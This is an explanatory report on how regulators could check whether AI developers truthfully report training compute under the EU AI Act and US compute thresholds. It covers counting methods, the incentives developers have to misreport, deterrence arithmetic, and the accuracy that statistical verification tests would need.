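# Checking whether an AI model was trained on more or less compute than its developer reported

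## What is training compute, and which rules depend on it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten. For example, 1e25 FLOP means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. FLOP is a total, whereas chip makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

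Since 2023, several governments have written compute thresholds into their AI rules. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes extra duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The developer (the company or group that trains the model) calculates how much compute its own model used. The verifier is the regulator, auditor or foreign government that checks this figure, and it usually starts with far less information than the developer.

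### What happens in training

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

Training repeats a short procedure called the training step, and a large run may repeat it a million times. The computer takes a batch of tokens from the training data and runs them through the model (the forward pass). It then calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions were. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. In the backward pass, the computer calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly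 larger. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A falling loss on the training data proves little by itself, because a model can memorize text. Developers therefore hold back some text, called the validation set, and never train on it. The loss on this set shows how well the model predicts text that is new to it. Developers also save a full copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals, so that a run doesn't have to start again when a chip breaks. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

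Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from a large, broad body of text. Shorter stages follow, including fine-tuning on smaller, selected data and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Pre-training has usually taken most of the compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one kind of fine-tuning for the largest Llama 3 model used roughly 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, though they call this an educated guess.

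### Counting from the model and its data

For each token in the forward pass, the computer multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token.

The backward pass has two jobs to do at each weight. It must carry the error signal back to the previous layer of the model, at the price of one multiplication and one addition. It must also work out how far the weight itself contributed to the error, and add the answer to a total for the batch, which costs another multiplication and another addition. That makes 4N operations per token. With D tokens in the training run, the whole count comes to

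C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP. Repeats count towards D. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the case of a model whose developer trained it on 61 billion tokens, 164 times over. D for that model is about 10 trillion.

For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, so training on each token takes 6 × 405 billion, or about 2.43e12 FLOP. Erben and colleagues use this formula to give a total of 3.8e25 FLOP, which implies that the model was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

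The formula's largest omission is part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in the same text. This compute grows with the length of the text. Llama's training texts were mostly about 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5 per cent of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. A detailed count that includes these effects comes to 4.06e25 FLOP, and the formula's result is about 6 per cent lower. The error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and for these N has to be the number of active weights.

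A verifier who has the finished model can count N directly. D is harder to determine because the weights file doesn't record how many tokens the model was trained on. Because C is proportional to D, a developer that declared only half its training tokens would also halve its reported compute.

### Counting from the chips

The second method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

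Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieved. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot begin until others finish. Erben and colleagues cite a usual range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on the use of compute in AI regulation, works through the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip. At its peak of 312 trillion operations per second, the chip performs about 1.9e20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 1e25 FLOP in that week would take about 53,000 such chips running constantly at peak speed.

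Meta used 16,384 of the newer H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would have taken about 68 days to perform 3.8e25 FLOP. At 20 per cent it would have taken about 136 days, and at 60 per cent about 45. Calculating the total therefore requires the utilisation rate as well as the number of chips and the length of the run.

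In practice, the two counts are fairly close. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, though this varied considerably between models. Both counts are estimates of the number of operations the hardware performed.

### The European Union: a notice above 1e25

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed reporting rules. It applies to "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as having systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack.

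The developer must report the figure itself to the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which carries the text of the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026. This can happen before training starts. In its guidelines, the Commission reasons that developers plan and allocate computing resources in advance, so it expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run. A developer must notify the Commission at that point if its estimate exceeds 1e25, and otherwise must keep tracking its actual compute use during and after training.

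Under the guidelines, the notice should give the amount of compute in FLOP to two significant figures (2.3e25, for instance) and explain how the developer estimated it. Developers may choose their own method as long as, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. There is a separate dispute about which operations to count. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

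A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and it must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

Developers of general-purpose models, including those below 1e25 FLOP, have a separate duty to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. This documentation must include the training time and the computational resources used in training. The Commission treats 1e23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty under certain conditions, unless their model is in the systemic-risk class.

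The Commission receives a compute figure without asking only from developers who put their own models above 1e25. A developer that puts its model at 9e24 keeps the figure on file, and a regulator sees it only on request.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can place the model in the class on its own initiative and fine the developer. It can also evaluate models itself, and it cites this power in a 2026 implementing regulation.

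### The United States: a line at 1e26

The United States had the first compute threshold in force anywhere. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set it at 1e26 operations, ten times the later European threshold. Companies training or planning to train a model above it had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

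The threshold remains in state law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which used a compute threshold to define the models it covered. Its successor, Senate Bill 53, became law in 2025. It covers models trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release a new model and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The largest companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and imposes similar duties.

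California and New York do not appear to require developers to file the operation count itself. Each developer compares its own total with the compute threshold and decides whether the law applies. A false count in either state would therefore show up, if at all, as a missing safety report, while in the EU it could also show up as a wrong number in a notice.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8e25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the European threshold but well under the American one. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 1e25 FLOP in April 2025 and just 2 were above 1e26. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 1e25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 1e26. These counts are worldwide, so they include some models that will never be on sale in Europe or fall under a state's law.

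### Why lawmakers chose compute, and the main objection

A regulator who wants to examine dangerous models before their release needs a way to identify them early. A model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists, but a developer can estimate training compute from its plans and add it up as training proceeds. Compute is also a number, which makes it easier to write into a statute than a phrase like "advanced AI". A training run near the threshold costs so much that the duties fall on rich companies and leave most universities and small firms alone.

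Training compute matters because it is related to what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. Across 231 language models in data from the research group Epoch AI, which Erben and colleagues reproduce, larger training runs tend to reach a lower loss. The relationship between loss and useful or dangerous abilities is less regular. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then jumped at around 2e22 FLOP of training compute.

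Heim and Koessler add that the threshold is hard to avoid, since a developer that trains with less compute will generally get a weaker model. But a developer could still use the full amount and report a smaller one.

The main objection to these thresholds is that compute predicts capability less well than it used to, partly because algorithms have improved. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that improvements in training language models have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 1e25 FLOP by using about 6e23 FLOP, which is far below either threshold.

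The other cause is the growing importance of what happens after pre-training. Erben and colleagues point to DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems at length, which used about 20 per cent of its compute after pre-training and improved far more than that share would suggest. They also describe an experiment in which about 2 per cent extra compute raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent. The model had 1.3 billion weights. Some newer systems improve further by doing more calculation while they answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

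Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these facts. Heim and Koessler call compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" and want regulators to use it only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, then choose safety measures based on later tests. This works well for harmless models that the filter catches, because their developers can explain why they are harmless, but less well for capable models that needed little compute, because the filter misses them. The Commission can still place such a model in the systemic-risk class based on other criteria, but it first has to find out that the model exists and what it can do.

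It is also unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 1e26, because they expect the current one to cover more models than regulators can examine, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Act allows the Commission to adjust the threshold without new legislation from Parliament.

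## Why would a developer report too little or too much?

A developer can evade the duties that apply above a compute threshold by reporting a figure below it. In the EU, the duties depend on the compute actually used, so they still apply, but a regulator has no reason to enforce them if it believes the false figure. The developer saves the money and staff time it would have spent on notification, evaluations, incident reports and security. It can also release the model sooner by avoiding tests for dangerous abilities, which may reveal problems it would have to fix before selling access. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for official registers of AI models, gives two reasons developers would rather not report: the time it takes and the further regulation that may follow.

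How much a developer gains by under-reporting depends on whether the reported figure is still above the regulatory threshold, which in Europe is 1e25 FLOP. A developer that used 3e25 FLOP and reported 2e25 would gain little there, since both figures are above the threshold. It would have to hide two-thirds of its compute to appear exempt, while a developer that used 1.2e25 would have to hide only a sixth.

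### A low figure or a missing model

Erben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-compliance. A developer may declare a model but understate its compute, so that the Commission does not treat the model as posing systemic risk. Or it may not declare the model at all and so evade every duty, including the documentation the Act requires for smaller models.

Declared and undeclared models need different investigations. With a declared model, the regulator can look for contradictions among the developer's claims. With an undeclared model, it first has to discover the training run. Erben and colleagues suggest doing this by tracking hardware, with cloud companies identifying their largest customers and regulators keeping a map of large computing clusters and their owners. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how governments could license advanced AI, points out that a firm with a secret model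 still has to train it, and that large training runs are detectable. Even so, it describes catching firms that hide or swap models as a "deep challenge".

A developer could also underreport compute by leaving out an earlier training run. Suppose it secretly trains a model with 8e24 FLOP, uses the weights to start a second run of 4e24 FLOP, and declares only the second run. The finished model took 1.2e25 FLOP to train, three times the declared figure. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives two motives for hiding an earlier run. The developer may want to avoid scrutiny, or it may have copied someone else's weights to save money.

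### Reasons to claim too much

A developer can also gain by claiming training that it never did. Most obviously, it can save money by doing less training than a customer or a rule requires. The missing part might be safety training, such as training on examples that teach a model to behave as its developer intends. Choi and colleagues add that a developer may skip required data because it doesn't want the model to learn from that data.

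A developer might also report too much compute to claim ownership of a model it stole. Researchers have proposed that a company could prove a model is its own by producing the history of the training run, including the checkpoints saved along the way. A thief with only the finished weights would have to invent that history, and so would claim training it never did.

A developer might also overstate its compute to influence the rules. One proposal is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories could then choose what to disclose to move it. A laboratory that overstated its largest run would raise the threshold for everyone, and some of its own smaller models might fall below it.

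Finally, a developer can report training it didn't do to hide training it did. Suppose it declares 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text but trains on only 8 trillion of them, plus 2 trillion undeclared tokens about breaking into computer systems. The token count and compute figure are correct, but the description of the data is false. Choi and colleagues note that this makes the hidden data harder to detect, because each stretch of training contains the expected number of data points. If the developer had used 6 trillion hidden tokens instead, the true total would be 14 trillion, and it would also have underreported its compute.

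### The covert adversary

How thorough a check needs to be depends on how much risk of being caught a dishonest developer will accept. Cryptographers face the same question when they design methods for parties who don't trust each other to compute a result together without revealing their private data. They have usually assumed either that a dishonest party still follows the procedure or that it will break any rule. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) proposed a more realistic "covert" adversary, which is willing to cheat only when it is unlikely to be caught.

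A method designed for this opponent only has to catch each attempt to cheat with at least some fixed probability, which cryptographers call the deterrence factor. Nargis and Hasan say in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* that such methods are significantly more efficient than those designed to withstand an opponent who will try anything.

Choi and colleagues assume that a dishonest AI developer is a covert adversary, meaning one that would cheat only if it expected not to be caught. A government that wanted near-certainty could repeat every training run in full, but they point out that it would spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. A much cheaper test may be enough if developers are afraid of being caught.

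A check on reported compute cannot assume that the developer will limit what it spends on a false record. A method for proving ownership of a model only has to defeat a thief who uses less compute than the original run, because otherwise the theft saves nothing. But a developer trying to avoid regulation has already paid for its run, and it may be willing to spend even more to make a false record convincing.

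### How likely must detection be?

The following example is hypothetical. A developer has a worldwide turnover of €1 billion a year and would save €2 million by under-reporting. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For this developer it is €30 million. If p is the probability that the regulator detects the lie and imposes the full fine, lying stops paying on average when

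p × €30 million > €2 million

which means when p is above about 7 per cent.

This assumes that the developer keeps the €2 million even after detection, but the regulator would probably make it carry out the duties it had avoided. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on how audits affect what people and AI systems report, counts the loss of that gain as well as the penalty. If true and false reports cost the same to prepare, its condition for deterring a false report is p × (V + L) ≥ V, where p is the probability of detection, V is the gain from lying and L is the penalty. With V at €2 million and L at €30 million, p must be at least 6.25 per cent. Forging a convincing training record would cost extra, which would lower the required probability further.

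A p of 7 per cent is harder to achieve than it sounds, because p is the product of several probabilities. Suppose the regulator examines one model in five, and its test detects half of the false reports it examines. The chance of detection is then 10 per cent. If only half of the detected cases end in a full fine, p is 5 per cent, which is too low to make lying unprofitable.

The result also depends heavily on the amounts. The table uses the simpler formula, and all its figures are invented except the legal limits on fines.

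| Case | Gain from lying | Loss if punished | Lying stops paying when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | €2 million | €30 million | 7% |
| The fine is a tenth of the maximum | €2 million | €3 million | 67% |
| Earlier release earns another €20 million | €22 million | €30 million | 73% |
| Detection also loses €50 million of business | €2 million | €80 million | 2.5% |
| Turnover is €100 million, so the €15 million limit applies | €2 million | €15 million | 13% |

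The value of an earlier release could easily exceed the cost of compliance, and in that case a 7 per cent chance of punishment would deter nobody. The risk to its reputation gives a developer a reason to report accurately, as does the Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the European market, which Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with many European customers, losing access could cost far more than the fine.

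Nobody yet knows how large the fines will be. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups wrote to urge the Commission to use its new powers, arguing that the system's credibility depends on penalties being used where appropriate (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission also faces political pressure not to impose penalties. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. A developer that expects the Commission to avoid such disputes will assume a lower p.

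### Has any developer done this?

There is no established public case of a developer deliberately giving a regulator a false figure for training compute, and no established evidence that developers size their models to stay just below a threshold.

It is too early to take much comfort from this, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests, one about safety and security and the other about copyright and summaries of training data. Neither was mainly about compute. Dishonest developers still face a risk when they respond, because the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer.

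If developers were avoiding the European threshold, unusually many models would fall just below 1e25 FLOP and few just above it. Outsiders would struggle to see this pattern. Erben and colleagues note that the two ways of estimating compute can differ by up to a factor of two, so a model estimated at 9e24 FLOP might be above the threshold. They also say that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about training methods or compute.

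Kumar and Manning count roughly 30 public models above 1e25 FLOP, which shows that many developers were willing to cross that threshold. But the count is from April 2025, four months before the duties began to apply, so it can't show how developers have behaved since.

Keeping a model below the threshold is legal, and for some developers it would be easier than lying. A company planning a run of 1.2e25 FLOP could get below the threshold by cutting its compute by a sixth, probably with little loss of capability, but one planning 4e25 would have to cut three-quarters. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a company that stayed below a fixed threshold would soon fall far behind the largest developers. Developers that want the performance of a much larger model without the duties are therefore the most tempted to lie, and they would have to underreport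 their compute by a large amount.

### Large companies and rival states

Some people doubt that the biggest AI companies would risk misreporting. *Certified Safe* borrows an argument from the regulation of medicines. Drug companies need approval for each new product, so even a profitable company has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. AI companies are in a similar position because newer models overtake their current ones every year. The comparison is weaker for the EU's AI Act, which requires a notice rather than an approval, but a company that plans to release models in Europe for years would still deal with the same office each time.

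The largest companies may also have less to gain from understating compute. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, although Meta has not. A company that has publicly accepted safety duties and already has staff to carry them out saves little by understating one model's compute. It would also have to rely on the employees who planned and ran the training to stay silent, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act.

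This argument is reasonable for a handful of well-known companies, but it applies much less to a new developer with no reputation to lose, or to one that expects to sell a single model and close. Choi and colleagues expect trust to become a poorer substitute for checking as more organisations learn to build large models.

The incentive to report honestly is weaker still between rival governments. If two countries agreed to limit training compute, each might gain a military advantage by exceeding the limit, and neither could fine the other as a regulator can fine a developer. A government might also help a developer hide a training run that the government had ordered. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, concludes that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification. It adds that where rivals have neither trust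 nor cooperative access, the chips and software used for verification would have to detect tampering, and several countries would need to audit them for secret backdoors. Some governments may still resist verification because figures on their computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information.

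## How large a misreport must a test be able to find?

No practical test can confirm a compute figure exactly, so a verifier has to decide how large a misreport it needs to find. That depends on how close the declared figure is to the threshold and how much honest developers disagree about what to count.

### Two tests of the amount of training data

Choi and colleagues define one test for each direction of misreporting. In both, the verifier has a checkpoint of the model and the developer's claim to have trained it on a certain sequence of n data points. The test for under-reporting must detect whether the developer trained on more than kn data points, for some k above 1, and the test for over-reporting must detect whether it trained on fewer than cn, for some c below 1.

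If a developer declares 10 trillion tokens, a test with k = 1.5 has to detect true totals above 15 trillion, and a test with c = 0.9 has to detect totals below 9 trillion. Neither test has to detect a true total of 12 trillion. k can also measure the misreport itself, so a developer that declares 10 trillion tokens and trains on 16 trillion has a k of 1.6.

A test can raise a false alarm by rejecting an honest report, or miss a false report by accepting it. For their wider problem of proving which data produced a model, Choi and colleagues require that a test reject an honest record with probability at most δ₁ and accept a false one with probability at most δ₂. Both limits should be far below one half. The limit on misses must hold against any forgery method that a developer could feasibly compute. Choi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that their methods meet this standard.

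False alarms matter because most reports are probably honest. Suppose a regulator tests 200 honest reports and 10 false ones, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 20 per cent. It will catch 8 of the false reports and wrongly reject 10 of the honest ones, so more than half of the developers it suspects will be innocent. A failed test at these error rates justifies a closer look but not a fine.

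A test that uses little compute will also miss small changes to the data. Suppose a developer declares a million data points, 10 of them false, and the verifier examines a random 1 per cent. The sample has about a 10 per cent chance of including any of the false points. With 1,000 false points, it would almost certainly include at least one. Choi and colleagues accept this limit and concentrate on misreports that affect a substantial fraction of the data.

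### From compute to data points

These tests measure data, while the laws set limits on compute. In the formula C = 6 × N × D, the number of active parameters, N, is the same in the true total and the declared one, so it cancels out when the verifier divides one by the other:

true compute ÷ declared compute = true tokens ÷ declared tokens = k

Repeats count towards D, so a developer could hand over the entire dataset and lie only about how many passes it made through the data. A verifier who examined the dataset would find nothing wrong.

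The cancellation works only if every token takes the same amount of compute, but in some stages of training the developer freezes part of the model, leaving those weights unchanged. Erben and colleagues estimate that a frozen weight uses four operations per token instead of six, so the verifier has to calculate the compute for each stage separately and add the results.

The formula badly underestimates compute when producing the training data takes more compute than training on it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4e13 FLOP to search for each move and about 1e11 FLOP to train on that move. An estimate based on the number of training examples would therefore include less than a five-hundredth of the compute.

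### A model with 70 billion parameters

Take an ordinary language model with 70 billion active parameters. Its developer declares 15 trillion training tokens, which gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3e24 FLOP

This is below the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to train the model on

1e25 ÷ (6 × 70 billion) = about 23.8 trillion tokens

The true number of tokens would then be about 1.6 times the declared number (23.8 ÷ 15). A test has to detect a k of about 1.6 to show whether this model is below the threshold. The same model would need about 238 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 1e26, which is a k of about 16, so a much cruder test would be enough.

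The k that a test must detect depends heavily on the declaration, as the following figures for the same model show.

| Declared tokens | Declared compute | k at which the true total reaches 1e25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 2.1e24 FLOP | 4.8 |
| 10 trillion | 4.2e24 FLOP | 2.4 |
| 15 trillion | 6.3e24 FLOP | 1.6 |
| 20 trillion | 8.4e24 FLOP | 1.2 |
| 23 trillion | 9.7e24 FLOP | 1.04 |

A dishonest developer has good reason to declare a figure just below the threshold. If it used 1.2e25 FLOP, it could declare 9.9e24, and its k would be only about 1.2. A test that detects a k of 1.6 would probably miss this. But the same test would catch any developer that used more than 1.6e25 FLOP, whatever figure below the threshold it declared.

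To catch over-reporting, it is often better to test one stage of training than the total. Suppose a rule requires 100 billion tokens of safety training and the developer skips all of it. That is less than 1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token run, so a test of the whole run would need a c above 0.99 to detect the omission. A test of the safety training alone would only have to distinguish zero tokens from 100 billion.

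### How accurate the evidence has to be

Suppose a verifier can estimate the number of training tokens with a typical random error of about 20 per cent in either direction. The estimate for an honest developer will sometimes be well above the true number. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the verifier has to accept estimates up to about 1.6 times the declared number to keep false alarms to 1 in 100.

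A developer with a k of 1.6 would then have an even chance of escaping detection, because the estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the cut-off. The miss rate falls to 1 in 100 only when k reaches about 2.5. If the typical error were 10 per cent instead of 20, the test could detect a k of about 1.6 with both error rates at 1 in 100. Settling the case of the 70-billion-parameter model with those error rates would require evidence that gives the token count to within about 10 per cent.

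A verifier that can follow up with a second, more expensive check may tolerate more errors in the first. With a typical error of 20 per cent and a cut-off at 1.3 times the declaration, the first check would wrongly flag about one honest developer in ten and miss about one in six developers with a k of 1.6. This might deter a developer that will cheat only if it expects to escape detection, provided the second check clears the honest developers that the first flagged.

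### How far two honest counts can differ

All of this assumes that an honest developer and an honest verifier would get the same number. For total compute, they often don't, because a count based on parameters and tokens can differ from one based on chips and time by up to a factor of 2.

A difference that large could put the 70-billion-parameter model below the European threshold by the developer's count and above it by a regulator's. The developer calculates 6.3e24 FLOP from the model's parameters and tokens, while the regulator multiplies chips by time and gets 1.26e25. The gap looks like a misreport by a factor of 2, although the developer declared every token.

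One cause of error is the number format. Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and each halving of the length typically doubles their peak speed. A regulator that assumes 8-bit numbers for a run that used 16-bit numbers will therefore get an estimate of compute twice the true figure. When a developer uses several formats on the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the fastest, though they acknowledge this may overestimate the total.

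Another cause is recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Repeating the entire forward pass adds 2N operations per token, which raises the total by a third, from 6N to 8N. For the 70-billion-parameter model, training compute would rise from 6.3e24 to 8.4e24 FLOP with no change in the data.

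A count from chips may or may not include recomputation, depending on how the developer defines utilisation. Some developers calculate utilisation from the tokens processed per second and the operations each token theoretically requires, which excludes recomputation. Others count the operations the chips actually perform, which includes it.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both counts and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For 6.3e24 and 1.26e25, this gives 8.9e24. The annex to their study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 8.4e24. Both results are below the threshold here, but for a model slightly closer to it, the choice of mean could determine whether the model counts as above it.

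The Commission's 2025 guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent. The true total can therefore be up to 1.3 times the reported figure if the 30 per cent is measured against the report, or up to about 1.43 times if it is measured against the true total. Either way, a developer that declares 6.3e24 FLOP and uses 1e25 exceeds the margin. Erben and colleagues are far more lenient about differences between a developer's own two counts, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.

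### What counts as training?

The choice of what to include can change the compute total by much more than a factor of 2. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, refers to computation used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. This wording is open to interpretation, and researchers have proposed quite different rules for what to count.

Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the final model's weights or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would exclude computation used to produce material that another developer could reuse, such as a standard dataset. To reduce paperwork, they would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20 per cent of the total. If a developer left these operations out of its figure, the true total could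 be up to 1.25 times the reported one.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that developers count everything they spend on a project, including services they buy from others, because they could move their computing into any category that was exempt. It would exempt models and data that others have released openly and free of charge. But a developer that released its own half-trained model and then continued training it would still have to count the earlier compute if the release was recent, for example within the previous six months.

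They also criticise the counting guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The guidance excludes recomputation and discarded runs. The table compares the two research proposals.

| Compute spent on | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the final model's weights | Count | Count |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Exclude | Count |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Exclude | Count |
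| Runs that the developer discards | Exclude | Count |
| Training meant only to reduce risks to society | Count | Exclude, if the developer can justify it |

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Rules that count only the smaller model's training can therefore give a very low compute figure for a capable model. Casper and colleagues criticise DeepSeek-V3's reported direct cost of less than $6 million for similarly leaving out the training of a teacher model.

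Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used a teacher with 400 billion active parameters and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens. At 2 operations per parameter per token, the teacher's forward passes took 1.2e25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would include them, which brings the total to 1.8e25. Casper and colleagues would also include the teacher's own training. If the developer trained the teacher on 15 trillion tokens as well, this adds 3.6e25 and makes the total 5.4e25. The total is only 6.3e24 FLOP under a rule that leaves out the teacher entirely. The developer declared the correct number of tokens in all three cases.

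Synthetic data, which other AI models generate, causes a similar dispute. Epoch AI estimates that generating such data took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though it calls this a relatively extreme case. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute because the data is reusable and an auditor would struggle to tell which model had produced it. But they note that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance capabilities. A developer in Europe that follows their recommendation may therefore count less compute than the law requires.

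Reinforcement learning is harder still. The model generates answers using about 2N operations per token, and the developer then trains it on some of them using 6N per token. If the developer trains on only one generated token in ten, generation takes 20N operations for every 6N of training. The total is 26N per training token, more than four times what the usual formula gives. Erben and colleagues would count generated answers that depend on the model's current state, but they would exclude outputs that never contribute to an update. A developer could cite either rule for the answers it discards.

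This dispute used to matter little because reinforcement learning took a small share of the compute. But Epoch AI estimated that compute for training models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total.

Developers can also build a model from existing ones. When a developer trains several specialised versions of one model and merges them, Erben and colleagues would count the shared training once and add the separate training of each version. For a mixture of experts assembled from already trained models, they would count only the compute of the largest. A developer that combined ten models trained with 1e25 FLOP each would therefore report 1e25 FLOP instead of 1e26. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could use this rule to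 hide compute, and suggest that regulators reconsider it if that happens.

### Telling a lie from a difference of definition

These disagreements are about which work to count in the total, so they don't affect whether the developer's statements about each piece of work are true. A developer that declares 15 trillion tokens and trains on 24 trillion has made a false statement under any counting rule. The same is true if it says that training started from random weights when it started from an earlier model, or if it hides some of its passes through the data.

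A developer that leaves out its teacher model and says so has not lied, even if the regulator decides that the teacher counts. A silent omission is harder to judge because the developer can blame an unclear definition. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report in which the developer lists each activity and justifies each exemption and estimate. Omitting the teacher from such a list would make the report false, and the developer would no longer have that excuse.

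An itemised report would also let the verifier test the number of tokens directly. Honest reports of this number should vary much less than honest reports of total compute, because training software has to keep track of its place in the data. Some uncertainty remains because a developer may return to an earlier checkpoint after a chip fails and process the same tokens again. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the frequent chip failures during Llama 3's training reduced utilisation by only about 1 per cent.

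The meaning of a discrepancy depends on where it appears. If a regulator's estimate of total compute is 1.6 times the reported figure, the cause could be recomputation, the wrong number format or a disagreement over synthetic data. If the developer trained on 1.6 times the tokens it declared for a particular run, none of these explains the difference, but it is hard to find evidence accurate enough to show it.

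### The case for ignoring anything below a factor of two

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a well-known proposal in which chips occasionally log the weights of the model they are training. The scheme guarantees detection, with high probability, only of runs that use at least twice the permitted compute, so it is not designed to find misreports as small as those discussed above.

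A large overrun is easier to detect than a small one, partly because evidence builds up as the run continues past the limit. Suppose the limit is 1e25 FLOP. Weights that a chip logged when the run had used 9e24 FLOP don't show a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. If the run ended at 1.01e25, only about the last 1 per cent of it was over the limit, and an inspector would be very unlikely to find weights logged then. If the run continued to 2e25, half of the computing took place over the limit and left far more evidence.

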